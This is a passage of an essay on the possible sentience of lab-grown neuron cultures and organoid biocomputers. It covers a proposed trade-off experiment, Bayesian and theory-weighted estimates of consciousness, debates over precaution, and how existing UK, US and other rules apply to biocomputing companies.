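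Both results could come from a rule that operates at each synapse. If neuron 1 fires shortly before neuron 2, the connection from 1 to 2 gets stronger. If it fires shortly afterwards, the connection gets weaker. Let $\Delta t$ be the time in milliseconds from neuron 1's spike to neuron 2's. In Masumori and colleagues' simulations, the change in the connection's strength is

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\left(1-\frac{1}{\tau_+}\right)^{\Delta t} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\[4pt] -A_-\left(1-\frac{1}{\tau_-}\right)^{-\Delta t} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

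where $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the size of the changes and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set how quickly they shrink as the gap between spikes grows.

Suppose that stimulation makes neuron 1 fire, and neuron 2 fires 5 milliseconds later. With $A_+ = 1$ and $\tau_+ = 20$, the connection gains 0.77. If neuron 2's spike switches off the stimulation, the connection keeps this gain, and neuron 2 becomes more likely to switch it off next time. If the stimulation continues and neuron 1 fires again 5 milliseconds after neuron 2, the connection weakens. With $A_- = 1.1$ and $\tau_- = 24$, one of the settings in the simulations, it loses 0.89, more than it gained, so stimulation that the cells can't switch off gradually loses its effect.

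Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, showed the strengthening in a simulation of just three neurons. They also trained 20 simulated networks of 100 neurons each, and 18 learned a more demanding version of the task. None of the networks had a separate reward system. Avoidance by a culture is therefore evidence of adaptation, and sometimes of learning, but very weak evidence of feeling.

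Simple mechanisms can also produce more complicated behaviour. Crump and colleagues report that a specific neuron makes the nematode worm *C. elegans* tolerate more danger when it is hungry, although the worm appears to be weighing risk against food. Their criterion for trade-offs therefore requires behaviour flexible enough to suggest that the animal compares harm and reward on a common scale.

### Building up from simple cultures

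*Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States* (Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues, 2024) proposes using simple cultures to find out which measurements are good evidence of consciousness or suffering. In a person, language, memory and attention are active at the same time as whatever produces an experience, so it is hard to separate them. A culture in a closed loop has far fewer processes to separate. Researchers would look for a proposed marker in cultures, animals and humans, then add cells, structure or richer stimulation to see what makes the marker appear. Kagan and colleagues call this "experimental neuroethics".

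Some researchers have proposed neural criticality, a pattern of activity balanced between order and disorder, as an index of consciousness. But flat cultures also came close to it, especially while playing a simulated game, so Kagan and colleagues conclude that criticality can't serve as a marker of consciousness by itself.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that the cultures were not conscious. Finding a marker in a culture could mean that the marker is unreliable or that the culture is conscious. If researchers always chose the first explanation, they would reject every marker they found in a culture and could never identify a conscious one. They should decide in advance which combination of results would count as a warning. It would also help to involve outsiders in that decision, because two of the four authors work for Cortical Labs and have an interest in related patents.

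This research could cause the harm it is meant to detect. If researchers keep adding complexity until a culture shows signs of suffering, the first culture to show them may already have suffered. Tests for unpleasant states are especially troubling because they require sending the culture a signal that might be unpleasant. Chinaia and Lavazza (2022), in *Cerebral Organoids and Biological Hybrids as New Entities in the Moral Landscape*, doubt that connecting organoids to non-living systems is as easy to justify as transplanting them into animals for medical research.

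Kagan, Duc and colleagues warn that premature restrictions could prevent researchers from learning where consciousness begins. They also note that cultures can replace experiments on animals, which are far more complex.

The objection is much stronger against some experiments than others. Cultures in existing machines already receive random pulses after bad moves. If those pulses feel bad, avoiding research on the question won't protect the cells. A test that used the same tissue and no harsher signals would add little risk and might reveal a problem. The case is much weaker for building tissue that satisfies Birch's brainstem rule just to see whether it can suffer, because that would create a new risk.

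### A trade-off experiment

The best model for such a test comes from hermit crabs, which prefer some shells to others. In one experiment, crabs given electric shocks left a preferred type of shell at an average of 17.7 volts and a worse type at 15.0 volts. The crabs may have weighed the shock against the value of the shell, but the shells also differed in shape, which may have changed how the current reached the crabs. The difference in voltage was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. In a later experiment, the smell of a predator made shocked crabs stay in their shells, but so did a very strong smell of mussels, so strong smells may simply have made the crabs less active.

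An experiment with cultures could avoid these problems by offering a choice between left and right, so that lower activity would not favour either. It could use the CL1 and a simpler version of Zhou and colleagues' simulated world, in which the agent repeatedly reaches a fork. Two orderly patterns of pulses, A and B, would serve as possible rewards, and random pulses as the possible penalty. All three would have the same voltage and number of pulses per second.

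Before each choice, the encoder would signal what was on each side, using separate electrodes for the reward and the amount of noise. If it combined them into one number, the weighing would happen in the encoder rather than in the cells. The encoder and decoder would stay fixed, and the offers would switch sides at random.

1. Teach the culture each signal separately. It should learn to choose A or B over an empty path, and an empty path over noise. If it doesn't, stop, because the experiment can't test for trade-offs.
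2. Offer A followed by noise on one side and an empty path on the other. Vary the noise from zero to four seconds, the length of DishBrain's random feedback, and find the duration at which the culture chooses A half the time. Do the same for B.
3. Offer A against B for the first time, with no noise and all feedback switched off so that the culture can't learn during the test.
4. Swap the cues for A and B, retrain the culture and repeat the test. Its preference should follow the reward and not the cue.

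If the culture compares everything on a common scale, step 2 predicts the result of step 3. Let $v_A$ be the value of A and $c$ the cost of each second of noise. A simple model of the choice is

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - ct)}}$$

where $t$ is the duration of the noise. The culture chooses A half the time when $t_A = v_A/c$. The same holds for B, so $v_A/v_B = t_A/t_B$. A culture that tolerates three seconds of noise for A but only one for B should therefore prefer A when it can choose between them.

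The experiment would use 12 cultures with live feedback and two control groups of the same size. Each culture in the first control group would receive a recording of the signals from a live culture, so its own activity would not affect the signals it received. The second group would receive only the cues. Both control groups are necessary because live cultures might do better than the first group only because uncontrollable stimulation had impaired it. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* explains that rats with severed spinal cords that received uncontrollable shocks later failed to learn even when they could control the shocks. All three groups would then play under the same live conditions. The team would also run the experiment on chips with no cells and on simulated networks that use the synapse rule described above.

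The team would fix the analysis in advance and count each culture once. If preferences in step 3 were unrelated to step 2, each live culture would have a 50% chance of matching its prediction, and the chance of at least 10 matches out of 12 would be $79/4096$, or about 2%. Ten matches would be a reasonable pass mark, provided the preferences also held when the cues were swapped.

If the simulated networks passed too, the result would add almost nothing to the case for sentience, because a simple synapse rule could explain it. If only the living cultures passed, they would have a good claim to meet the criterion for trade-offs. They might also meet the criterion for associative learning, if the random pulses count as a substitute for harm. Meeting two criteria counts as "some evidence of sentience" in Crump and colleagues' scheme, so the team should stop using noise and seek outside review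 before continuing.

Failure would count against sentience if the cultures had clearly learned all the signals. For example, they might avoid any noise, however valuable the reward, or trade noise against A and B separately but show no matching preference between A and B. Either result would suggest separate learned responses with no common scale of good and bad. The evidence would be stronger if another laboratory found the same result with different cultures and signals. Failure at step 1 would be much weaker evidence, and today's cultures may well fail there, given how little they seem to have learned in Zhou and colleagues' simpler task.

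## Judging how likely consciousness is and whether precaution is due

Before an ethics board can make much use of fourteen scores, a list of living properties and some brain signals, someone has to estimate how likely the tissue is to be conscious given this evidence. Bayes' theorem does this with simple arithmetic, but choosing the inputs is hard. Inputs below without a source are invented to show how the calculation works.

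### Updating on an indicator

The calculation starts from a prior, which is the assessor's credence before looking at the evidence. Suppose the prior for a neuron culture is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that learning from feedback, which AE-1 requires, is three times as common in conscious systems as in unconscious ones. If $C$ means that the culture is conscious and $I$ that it has the indicator, then

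$$\frac{P(C\mid I)}{P(\text{not }C\mid I)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(I\mid C)}{P(I\mid \text{not }C)} = \frac{1}{999}\times 3$$

This is a credence of about 0.3%. The evidence tripled the credence, but the result is still small.

The CL1 culture scored only "partial" on AE-1, so 0.3% is too high. One solution is to calculate the credence with and without the indicator, then average the two, weighted by how likely the culture is to have or lack it. Suppose that 60% of conscious systems and 20% of unconscious ones learn from feedback. Lacking the indicator would then multiply the odds by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and leave a credence of 0.05%. An assessor who thinks the culture is equally likely to have or lack the indicator should end up at about 0.17%. An "unknown" score should leave the credence unchanged.

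Now suppose that later tests show the culture also meets AE-2, which requires a model of how its outputs change its inputs, and that AE-2 is also three times as common in conscious systems. The two indicators are not independent, because a culture would have to learn such a model from the results of its own activity. Multiplying the odds by nine, to get 0.9%, would therefore overstate the evidence. Suppose that three-quarters of the systems that learn from feedback also build the model, whether or not they are conscious, and that no other systems do. Then 45% of conscious systems and 15% of unconscious ones meet AE-2, and all of them also meet AE-1. Meeting both indicators multiplies the odds by $0.45/0.15 = 3$, the same as meeting AE-1 alone. In real systems the overlap is probably less complete, so the right factor may lie between three and nine.

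*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* illustrates the mistake with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

Treating related missing indicators as independent can cause the same error in the other direction, making consciousness seem too unlikely. The culture failed all four global workspace indicators. If each failure independently halved the odds of consciousness, the four together would divide them by 16. But the tissue's lack of specialised modules accounts for most of these failures, so dividing by 16 would count the same evidence more than once. The assessor should group related indicators and judge what each group shows as a whole.

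### Averaging over theories

The calculation so far assumes that functional indicators are the right evidence, which is only true on some theories. To allow for the others, the assessor gives each family of theories a weight, estimates the chance that the culture is conscious if that family is correct, and adds up the products:

$$P(C) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here is one invented set of numbers:

| View | Weight | Chance of consciousness if the view is correct | Contribution |
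|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| Biological | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| IIT | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Total | 1 | | 5.45% |

The total is about 5.5%, and 92% of it comes from IIT. An assessor who moved 0.09 of the weight from IIT to functionalism would get about 1%. One who dropped IIT and rescaled the other weights would get 0.5%. All three assessors could agree about what is on the chip and have estimates that differ by up to a factor of eleven.

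New functional evidence also barely changes the total. If a well-run experiment showed that the culture learns from feedback, and the functionalist chance tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, the total would rise only from 5.45% to 5.55%. Years of careful work on the fourteen indicators could make no noticeable difference, while a short argument about IIT could change the total several-fold.

The chance that the culture can suffer could be much lower than the 5.5% total. An assessor who gives IIT a 10% chance of being right can't ignore that when making a decision, but consciousness doesn't have the same moral importance on every row of the table. A system can be conscious under IIT with a very low Φ, and the theory doesn't imply that its experience would feel good or bad. Birch points out that IIT's proponents have not yet offered a theory of valence.

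IIT's contribution may also have little to do with neurons, since a kidney organoid could be conscious under this theory too. An assessor alarmed by the 5% should work out the figure for kidney tissue and consider whether that is alarming too.

Assessors should therefore publish the whole table. If they have to give one number, they should state which theory accounts for most of it and how much the number changes under other reasonable weights.

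### The Digital Consciousness Model

The Digital Consciousness Model is a far more elaborate version of this calculation, built by a team mostly from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It works roughly like this:

1. Experts estimate how likely it is that a system has each of 206 indicators, such as being carbon-based or having consistent preferences.
2. A program turns each estimate into a random yes or no. If the experts say 80%, the answer is yes in about 80% of runs.
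3. The answers raise or lower the probability that the system has each of 20 broader features, such as recurrence or agency. Related indicators feed into the same feature, which limits double-counting.
4. Thirteen "stances", some of them scientific theories and others looser perspectives, turn the features into probabilities of consciousness.
5. The team averages the stances, either equally or by how plausible 13 experts found them.

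The team has published results for humans, chickens, the leading language models of 2024 and ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s. It started from a prior of one in six for all four.

| System | Resulting credence | Factor by which the evidence changed the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 28 |
| Chickens | 49% | 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | Under 1% | 0.05 |

The team does not endorse the percentages, because they depend heavily on a prior that it chose partly to make the differences easy to see. It is more confident about the order of the systems and about whether the evidence raised or lowered each credence. If the prior were 0.1% and the factor of 28 for humans stayed the same, humans would end up with less than a 3% chance of being conscious. The indicators leave out introspection, which is the best evidence people have that they are conscious, so anyone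 who starts at 0.1% should expect even very good indicator evidence to leave a low credence.

The estimate for language models was 8% whether the stances were weighted equally or by the experts' ratings. But estimates from individual stances ranged from 2% to 57%, so a user with firm views about which stances are right could get a very different answer.

### What the model would need for living tissue

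The team mentions future work on systems that blur the line between biological and artificial, but expects trouble finding enough experts on unfamiliar systems. Even for language models, it received only 16 survey responses, ten of them partial, and it received two for chickens.

The biggest problem is that the model treats each feature as a separate contribution to the probability of consciousness, and more responses would not solve this. The model can't represent a theory on which two features matter only in combination, such as Block's meat hypothesis, which requires both the right mechanism and the right functional roles.

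The effect on a neuron culture could be large. The stance called "biological analogy", for which the team cites Seth and Block among others, gives most weight to biological similarity. Having that feature multiplies the odds by about 45. Suppose the experts were certain that a culture had it and equally certain that the culture lacked the stance's other five features, which are computational similarity to conscious systems, complexity, intelligence, representation and flexibility. By the published formulas, the five absences together would multiply the odds by only about 0.14. Starting from one in six, or odds of 1 to 5, the result would be

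$$\frac{1}{5}\times 45\times 0.14 \approx 1.3$$

That is a credence of about 56% that a dish of neurons is conscious, even though it showed no notable behavior. Seth and Block would presumably reject this result. A version for living tissue would have to let one missing requirement cancel the effect of the others.

The IIT stance would also need changes. It counts selective attention and computational similarity as evidence of consciousness, but for tissue it should be based on how the cells physically affect one another. None of the 13 stances represents the midbrain theories, and the free energy principle is only on the team's list of possible additions.

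Many existing questions, such as whether a system follows instructions for using tools or gives a consistent account of itself, would be pointless for a neuron culture. The surveys would need questions about tissue, such as whether feedback signals help process the input and whether anything regulates arousal. The experts would also have to score the cells and the whole machine separately.

### Birch's three categories

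Even a reliable credence would not settle what to do, because that also depends on what is at stake. If a precaution costs $c$ and would prevent an amount of harm $h$ in the event that the tissue is sentient, it is worth taking when

$$p\,h > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of sentience. A precaution that costs almost nothing could be justified at 0.1%, and an expensive one might not be justified at 5%. There is no single credence at which precaution becomes due.

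Nobody knows $h$ for a neuron culture, and Birch thinks precise, agreed values of $p$ are out of reach for organoids as well. He expects ethics boards to weigh the risks in broad terms instead. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends replacing "Is it sentient?" with the practical question of whether the system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither.

An investigation priority is a system that does not yet qualify as a sentience candidate but plausibly could after further research, and that people affect in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch classes adult insects as sentience candidates, and insect larvae, spiders and nematode worms as investigation priorities. Disconnected spinal cords and ordinary tissue samples are not sentience candidates.

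Birch counts a system as a candidate only if the evidence is detailed enough to guide precautions, so a 5% credence that a culture is conscious doesn't make it a candidate if that credence comes from IIT. Even if IIT were true, nobody would know which signals to avoid, because the theory doesn't explain what makes an experience feel bad. A much smaller credence based on signs of aversion could be more useful, since those signs would identify a possible harm and a way to reduce it.

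None of today's biocomputers looks like a sentience candidate. They lack anything like a brainstem, they score low on the functional indicators, and no experiment has shown that they weigh good against bad. Closed-loop cultures have a reasonable claim to be investigation priorities, because their owners control everything that happens to them and the trade-off experiment described earlier could produce relevant evidence. The claim is weaker for an organoid used as a fixed reservoir, because the tissue cannot act on what happens to it. It would be stronger if the company kept the same tissue for many months or connected it to a closed loop.

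### What counts as proportionate

On Birch's principle, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions are proportionate. Those precautions need not include a ban, and people can reasonably disagree about what they should be. Birch suggests that informed citizens' panels decide by asking whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with how we treat similar risks.

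A ban on all neuron cultures would fail the test of necessity because it would stop much research with hardly any risk. A rule against random feedback pulses would impose little burden, but it might not be adequate, because nobody knows whether the pulses feel bad or whether replacing them with silence would be any better.

Birch has two main proposals for any type of organoid that becomes a candidate. One is to ban its creation, temporarily or indefinitely. The other is to allow research after an ethics board has weighed the harms and benefits, as boards already do for animal research. As part of its review, the board would consider whether a simpler organoid could serve the same purpose. *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* (Birch and Browning, 2020) had already proposed applying animal-research rules to organoids that showed certain neurological warning signs.

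Birch argues that a lack of pain receptors doesn't show that tissue can't be harmed. People who have lost a limb can feel pain in the missing limb, so the brain's pain mechanisms can be active without their usual input. An organoid that developed similar pathways might activate them unpredictably. This is a reason to watch for such pathways, although nobody has reported them in a biocomputer.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, object that an appeal to precaution doesn't settle which error to avoid. Someone who most wants to avoid suffering will restrict an activity on weak evidence, but someone who most wants to protect human liberty can also call it cautious to wait for strong evidence before restricting anything. Birch answers that treating sentient beings as if they felt nothing tends to cause terrible harm, while the opposite mistake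 usually does less damage and is easier to control. This seems right for undemanding measures such as keeping records, but it is less convincing for a ban that would delay medical research, because patients could be harmed too.

They also find it unclear how Birch separates credible theories from speculative ones, since he dismisses the view that plants are sentient but takes the midbrain theories seriously. How neuron cultures are classified depends almost entirely on where that line falls. Birch thinks IIT is too speculative, which would make the cultures investigation priorities at most. If IIT is credible, the cultures have a realistic possibility of consciousness, and so do many other kinds of tissue. The categories avoid false precision, but they depend on the same judgement about IIT that most influenced the 5.5% estimate.

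### "Not impossible" and "likely"

*Neural Organoids*, published online in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* in April 2026, argues that restrictions on organoid research are premature. It considers three ways to argue that organoids could be sentient.

According to the paper, comparing cortical organoids with animals is not a good way to judge whether they are conscious, because organoids lack pain receptors, ways to combine the senses, and behaviour. They are also much simpler than even a mouse's brain, which has about 68 million intricately arranged neurons. Theories of consciousness don't help much either. Most of the well-supported ones assume a brain with specialised regions, so measures developed for such brains are unreliable in organoids. If panpsychism is right that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, an organoid would be conscious in some sense, but that wouldn't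 settle whether such tiny experiences matter morally.

The paper then notes that "possible" can mean either "not impossible" or "likely". Almost everyone can accept that sentience in an organoid is possible in the first sense, but an argument that goes on to treat the organoid as though sentience were likely has switched to the second. The paper would allow restrictions only once there is a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" that a type of organoid can have experiences that feel good or bad.

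This is a fair criticism of some arguments for precaution. Browning and Veit (2023) describe a proposal by Zilio and Lavazza to treat potentially conscious organoids as if they were conscious. Without a test of how strong the potential has to be, the proposal could apply to almost any living tissue. But the criticism doesn't apply to Birch's argument, because he also excludes mere logical possibilities. His "realistic possibility" is close to the paper's own threshold.

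Many probabilities also lie between "not impossible" and "likely". A house fire is unlikely in any given year, but people still buy smoke alarms because an alarm is cheap and a fire is terrible. Similarly, a 1% chance of serious suffering could justify some precautions, even though sentience would remain very unlikely. The paper partly accepts this, since it sets its threshold below "likely" and describes a middle path of routine welfare monitoring and independent ethics review, with moratoria reserved for stronger evidence. But it concludes that today's organoids are too rudimentary even for proportionate regulation. Without routine monitoring, it is hard to see who would notice when organoids had crossed the threshold.

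One warning sign the paper proposes is activity that exceeds accepted thresholds of perturbational complexity, although it has just argued that such measures are unreliable in organoids. It also proposes that warning signs should fit the predictions of more than one theory. A midbrain organoid with sleep-wake cycles might satisfy only the midbrain theories, so it would be a sentience candidate under Birch's brainstem rule but might not trigger precautions under the paper's proposal.

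The paper's case is stronger for isolated organoids than for biocomputers, which have inputs and outputs. It discusses DishBrain and is right that improvement at Pong implies nothing about feelings, since a smartphone can do far more and no one thinks it sentient. Even so, the lack of behaviour is a gap in the evidence only until a company builds a closed loop. The lack of senses may be temporary too. Birch cites a 2021 experiment in which organoids spontaneously grew optic vesicles, the structures that develop into eyes.

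The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. *Neural Organoids* predicts that the threshold will stay out of reach in the near to medium term. Birch, writing about AI, advises that regulation should prepare for credible developments before they happen. Preparing early will waste some effort if the forecast is right, but waiting could mean that the first sentient organoids arrive before anyone has rules for them. The best response is to begin with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse.

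### Does the question distract from nearer problems?

Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, worry more about how precaution affects priorities than about its logic. They think speculation about conscious organoids distracts from existing problems, such as contaminated cell lines, biased algorithms and the misuse of donors' data. They attribute this speculation to media hype, vivid phrases like "mini-brain", and the spread of worries about advanced AI into a field where they don't fit. They fear that laws based on imagined capacities would lead to unjustified bans and undermine trust in useful technology.

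They sort risks into three levels. "Observed" risks have already occurred in related technologies, "plausible" risks are credible but have not yet occurred in systems that combine organoids and AI, and "possible" risks are speculative, with no evidence for or against them. Artificial consciousness is the only risk they list as "possible".

The classification is useful, but it ranks risks by evidence and not severity, and a rare disaster can deserve more attention than a common nuisance. The definition of "possible" also doesn't fit consciousness well, because there is evidence against consciousness, including the lack of embodiment that Harris and colleagues mention in the same entry. Several of their nearer risks, such as tumours or immune rejection after a transplant, don't arise when the tissue stays on a chip. Others do, including variation between batches of organoids and closed loops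 in which a program learns to exploit a flawed score. Any test of whether the cells have learned something has to account for both.

Their best argument concerns brain tissue that surgeons have removed from people or animals. This tissue can be much larger than an organoid, with mature cells and structure, and may once have helped store memories, yet hardly anyone treats it as conscious. It would be inconsistent to worry about a small, immature organoid while ignoring such tissue.

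This comparison is a good reason for a low credence, and Birch makes a similar point about the cortical samples that neuroscientists have studied for years. But the usual attitude to removed tissue is partly a convention, so we could also be consistent by looking at that tissue more carefully. Removed tissue is also cut off from most of the brain, whereas companies can keep adding regions, connections and feedback to what they grow. The comparison therefore supports a relaxed attitude to today's cultures, but not to every future one.

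Whether concern about consciousness crowds out other work is an empirical question. Attention is limited, and headlines about sentient brains in dishes probably distort it. But some measures serve both purposes. For example, a log of what tissue a machine contains, the tissue's age and the stimulation it receives would help with reproducibility now and with welfare later. Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* accepts that organoids do not currently show the kind of biological complexity associated with sentience. It still calls for guidance on best practice because researchers and ethics committees lack shared standards.

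Harris and colleagues also accept that consciousness would become a practical issue if several indicators began to point the same way, and they want ethicists to specify early warning signs. Finding those signs would require a modest programme of tests, which is roughly what calling closed-loop cultures an investigation priority would involve.

### The argument from the free energy principle

Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue for more caution in *Playing Brains*. They start from the free energy principle, the theory behind DishBrain, and think it reasonable to use the same framework to judge whether such a system could be conscious. They choose a theory by Mark Solms that links consciousness to free energy, and conclude that DishBrain itself may not be conscious but that improved versions very possibly could be. They then draw on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has argued that research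 shouldn't risk creating artificial systems that can suffer.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because researchers can use the free energy principle to design feedback without accepting that free energy explains feelings.

Choosing Solms's theory creates another problem because it is a midbrain theory. Under it, making a cortical culture like DishBrain larger or better at games should matter much less for consciousness than adding something that works like a brainstem. Milford and colleagues also treat the culture's learning as arguably a sign of development, but its improvement didn't clearly last from one session to the next.

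The appeal to suffering is harder to dismiss. If a company designs a signal that a network tends to avoid, then improves the network until it avoids the signal in flexible and lasting ways, it moves closer to the conditions in which suffering would be most plausible. This can happen without the company intending it, because better avoidance may simply mean better performance. Before making the tissue more complex, a developer therefore has reason to check whether the network could be trained equally well with a gentler signal.

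In a commentary that Milford and colleagues discuss, Kagan and his co-authors objected to precaution, arguing that a ban without evidence of consciousness would be undesirable and perhaps unethical, given the benefits of the research. This is a good argument against banning today's cultures but a poor one against monitoring or review, which would sacrifice very few of those benefits.

### The benefit to animals

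One of those benefits is that human organoids could reduce animal suffering by replacing some animal experiments. For certain brain conditions, they may be better models than mice. Scientists have aimed for over fifty years to replace animals in research, use fewer of them and refine experiments to cause less pain, but Birch notes that the number of animals used has risen drastically in that time. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, also mentions the hope of relying less on animals, along with the possibility that more sophisticated organoids could develop sentience.

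It would be strange to forbid research on tissue that is very probably not sentient if laboratories then did the same research on mice, which are sentient. Birch therefore wants ethics boards to compare the two options. He would also consider bans on the more harmful animal experiments that organoids could replace.

Only some uses have this benefit, however. A culture that replaces mice in a drug test may spare them pain, but a company can't use that to justify a culture that plays Doom or looks for simulated food, because it replaces no animal. The comparison also has to include everything the work requires, such as any animals killed to supply cells.

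The number of subjects also matters. Suppose an experiment could use either 20 mice or 400 cultures that each have a 1% chance of being sentient. The expected number of sentient subjects is 20 with mice and 4 with cultures, so the cultures look better unless each could suffer much more than a mouse. But cultures may become cheap, and a commercial service could run 10,000 of them, which would raise the expected number to 100.

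The average also does not show how the risk is distributed. The cultures would probably all be sentient or all not be, because they would be made in the same way and most of the uncertainty is about which theory of consciousness is right. The company would therefore have roughly a 99% chance of harming no one and a 1% chance of running 10,000 sentient systems at once. A precaution that looks excessive for one culture in a laboratory could be proportionate for a data centre full of them, even if the tissue were the same.

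## What existing rules require of a biocomputing company

Existing rules mostly protect people who donate cells, animals used in research, and human embryos. Very few mention neurons in a machine. The example in this section is a company that collects blood from volunteers, turns it into neurons, trains them in a closed loop, sells some of the machines, rents out the others and eventually throws the tissue away. A country's laws bind every such company operating there. Funders and journals can impose conditions only on companies that want a grant or a publication. Professional guidelines are voluntary unless a law, a funder or a journal makes them mandatory.

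*Neural Organoids*, a May 2026 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, traces UK law stage by stage. It finds that UK laws and regulators cover some of the steps that lead to neural organoids, but not the organoids themselves. The report is separate from the journal article of the same name discussed earlier.

### Obtaining donor cells

The law is strictest at this first stage. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, an organisation that stores blood or skin for research needs a licence from the Human Tissue Authority under the Human Tissue Act 2004. It also needs the donor's "appropriate consent", which a living adult must give personally.

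The Act ties this consent to a list of purposes, of which the relevant one is research into disorders or the functioning of the human body. A company that grows neurons to study how they learn fits that description easily, but one that only wants a more efficient processor does not. In Switzerland, where FinalSpark works, the Human Research Act similarly covers research into diseases and into the structure and function of the body, but it exempts anonymised biological material.

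In the United States, the rules depend largely on who funds the research. The Common Rule, the federal rules on human subjects, applies mainly to federally funded research. The Nuffield Council describes a dual-track system in which private money and permissive state laws allow work that federal funds would not support. The rules also depend partly on funding in Australia, where Cortical Labs is based. Institutions that take money from the National Health and Medical Research Council must follow a national statement on research ethics, while state laws govern the removal of tissue from donors.

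The company could avoid much of this by buying an existing cell line, a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. The UK Act excludes material created outside the human body, so the authority does not regulate a line of reprogrammed cells as human tissue. The main safeguard is then voluntary. Many institutions use guidelines published by the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's leading professional body. The ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) accepts lines from commercial vendors if the vendor made and distributed them in line with the donor's original consent. A company that buys cells therefore has much lighter legal duties than one that collects them, although the donor has just as much at stake.

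Rules are tighter for cells from embryos. Germany allows the import and use of embryonic lines only if they were derived before 1 May 2007, and a federal institute must approve each project. In the UK, anyone who derives a new embryonic line under a research licence must deposit it in the UK Stem Cell Bank, whose committee reviews requests to use it. These rules don't apply to companies that reprogram adult cells.

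### Turning the cells into neurons

The ISSCR guidelines exempt Category 1A research from specialised stem-cell review, require researchers to report Category 1B research to the specialised committee, and require that committee's approval for Category 2 research. Category 3 covers research that nobody should do, at least for now. Reprogramming adult cells, turning them into neurons and growing organoids in culture all belong to Category 1A. Ordinary laboratory committees should still assess this work, and researchers who are unsure of the category can ask the specialised committee.

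The guidelines justify the exemption for brain organoids on the ground that nothing in their biology so far suggests consciousness or pain. They advise researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together.

This passage dates from 2021, although the guidelines carry a 2025 date. The August 2025 update changed only the sections on embryo models (ISSCR, 2025), so the society wrote its assessment of brain organoids a year before the DishBrain paper appeared. The passage does not mention closed loops, and connecting an exempt organoid to a game would not obviously move it out of Category 1A.

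The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached a similar view at about the same time. Their report, dated 8 April in Heidt's *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models*, covered organoids, transplants of human cells and human-animal chimeras. *Human brain organoid code of conduct* (Hoppe, Habib and colleagues, 2023) quotes its conclusion that organoids were "extremely unlikely" to have awareness, emotion or pain in the foreseeable future. The report gave non-binding advice. There may be no follow-up report, because the academies write such reports only when someone pays for them, as participants pointed out at a November 2025 conference in Asilomar, California. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the conference proceedings, also notes that the ISSCR has substantially revised its guidelines only three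 times in 18 years.

Some stem-cell committees at research institutions are stricter than the guidelines and now review all neural organoid work, according to a contributor to The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation*. A private company may have no such committee. Journals could partly make up for this by asking for proof of ethics review, an idea discussed at the 2025 Asilomar Conference, but that would affect only companies that publish.

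Singapore's official advice has concentrated on subjects other than brain organoids. Its Bioethics Advisory Committee opened a consultation on brain research with *Ethical, Legal and Social Issues in Neuroscience Research* (2013), and its October 2025 report, summarised in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bioethics Advisory Committee publishes report on ethical, legal, and social issues* (2025), is about editing the human genome. A working group of scientists, philosophers and lawyers that met in Singapore in November 2024 did make recommendations on brain organoids. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Register, Veit and colleagues, 2026) calls for robust consent and for regulation that can adapt as the science changes. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs is a co-author, so at least one company has helped to shape these recommendations, but they have no legal force.

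The UK may soon have its own best-practice guidance on neural organoids, including on sentience. In a notice, the British Neuroscience Association reports a July 2026 agreement to form an alliance that will write this guidance (BNA, 2026).

### Training the cells

Training is where questions about welfare would arise, and neither animal-welfare law nor human-subject law seems to reach it.

The UK's main law on animal research, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, protects living vertebrates other than humans, along with cephalopods such as octopuses. It does not cover a dish of human neurons. If a company takes neurons from mouse embryos, the Act regulates what happens to the mice but does not protect the cells once they are in a dish. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 extended legal recognition of sentience to crabs and lobsters, but not to tissue, and set up a committee to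 examine how government policy affects animals.

These laws protect whole animals, so they might protect a mouse but not a system built from its brainstem. Birch imagines such a system, in which an organoid is connected to a living mouse brainstem. It would have a much stronger claim to sentience than a CL1, but an isolated brainstem is hard to describe as a living vertebrate. When an organoid is transplanted into a whole mouse, the host is still a protected animal. ISSCR recommends that the committee reviewing such work include someone with expertise in stem cells or developmental biology.

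Human-subject rules protect the donor. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or biological samples. Drawing a volunteer's blood for a study counts as human-subject research, but working with an existing cell line usually doesn't if the researchers can't readily identify the donor. In the UK, HRA (2026), a statement from the Health Research Authority, places neural organoid research within the authority's remit "if it involves people or their tissue". Under rules like these, sending random pulses to a culture doesn't count as a procedure on a person.

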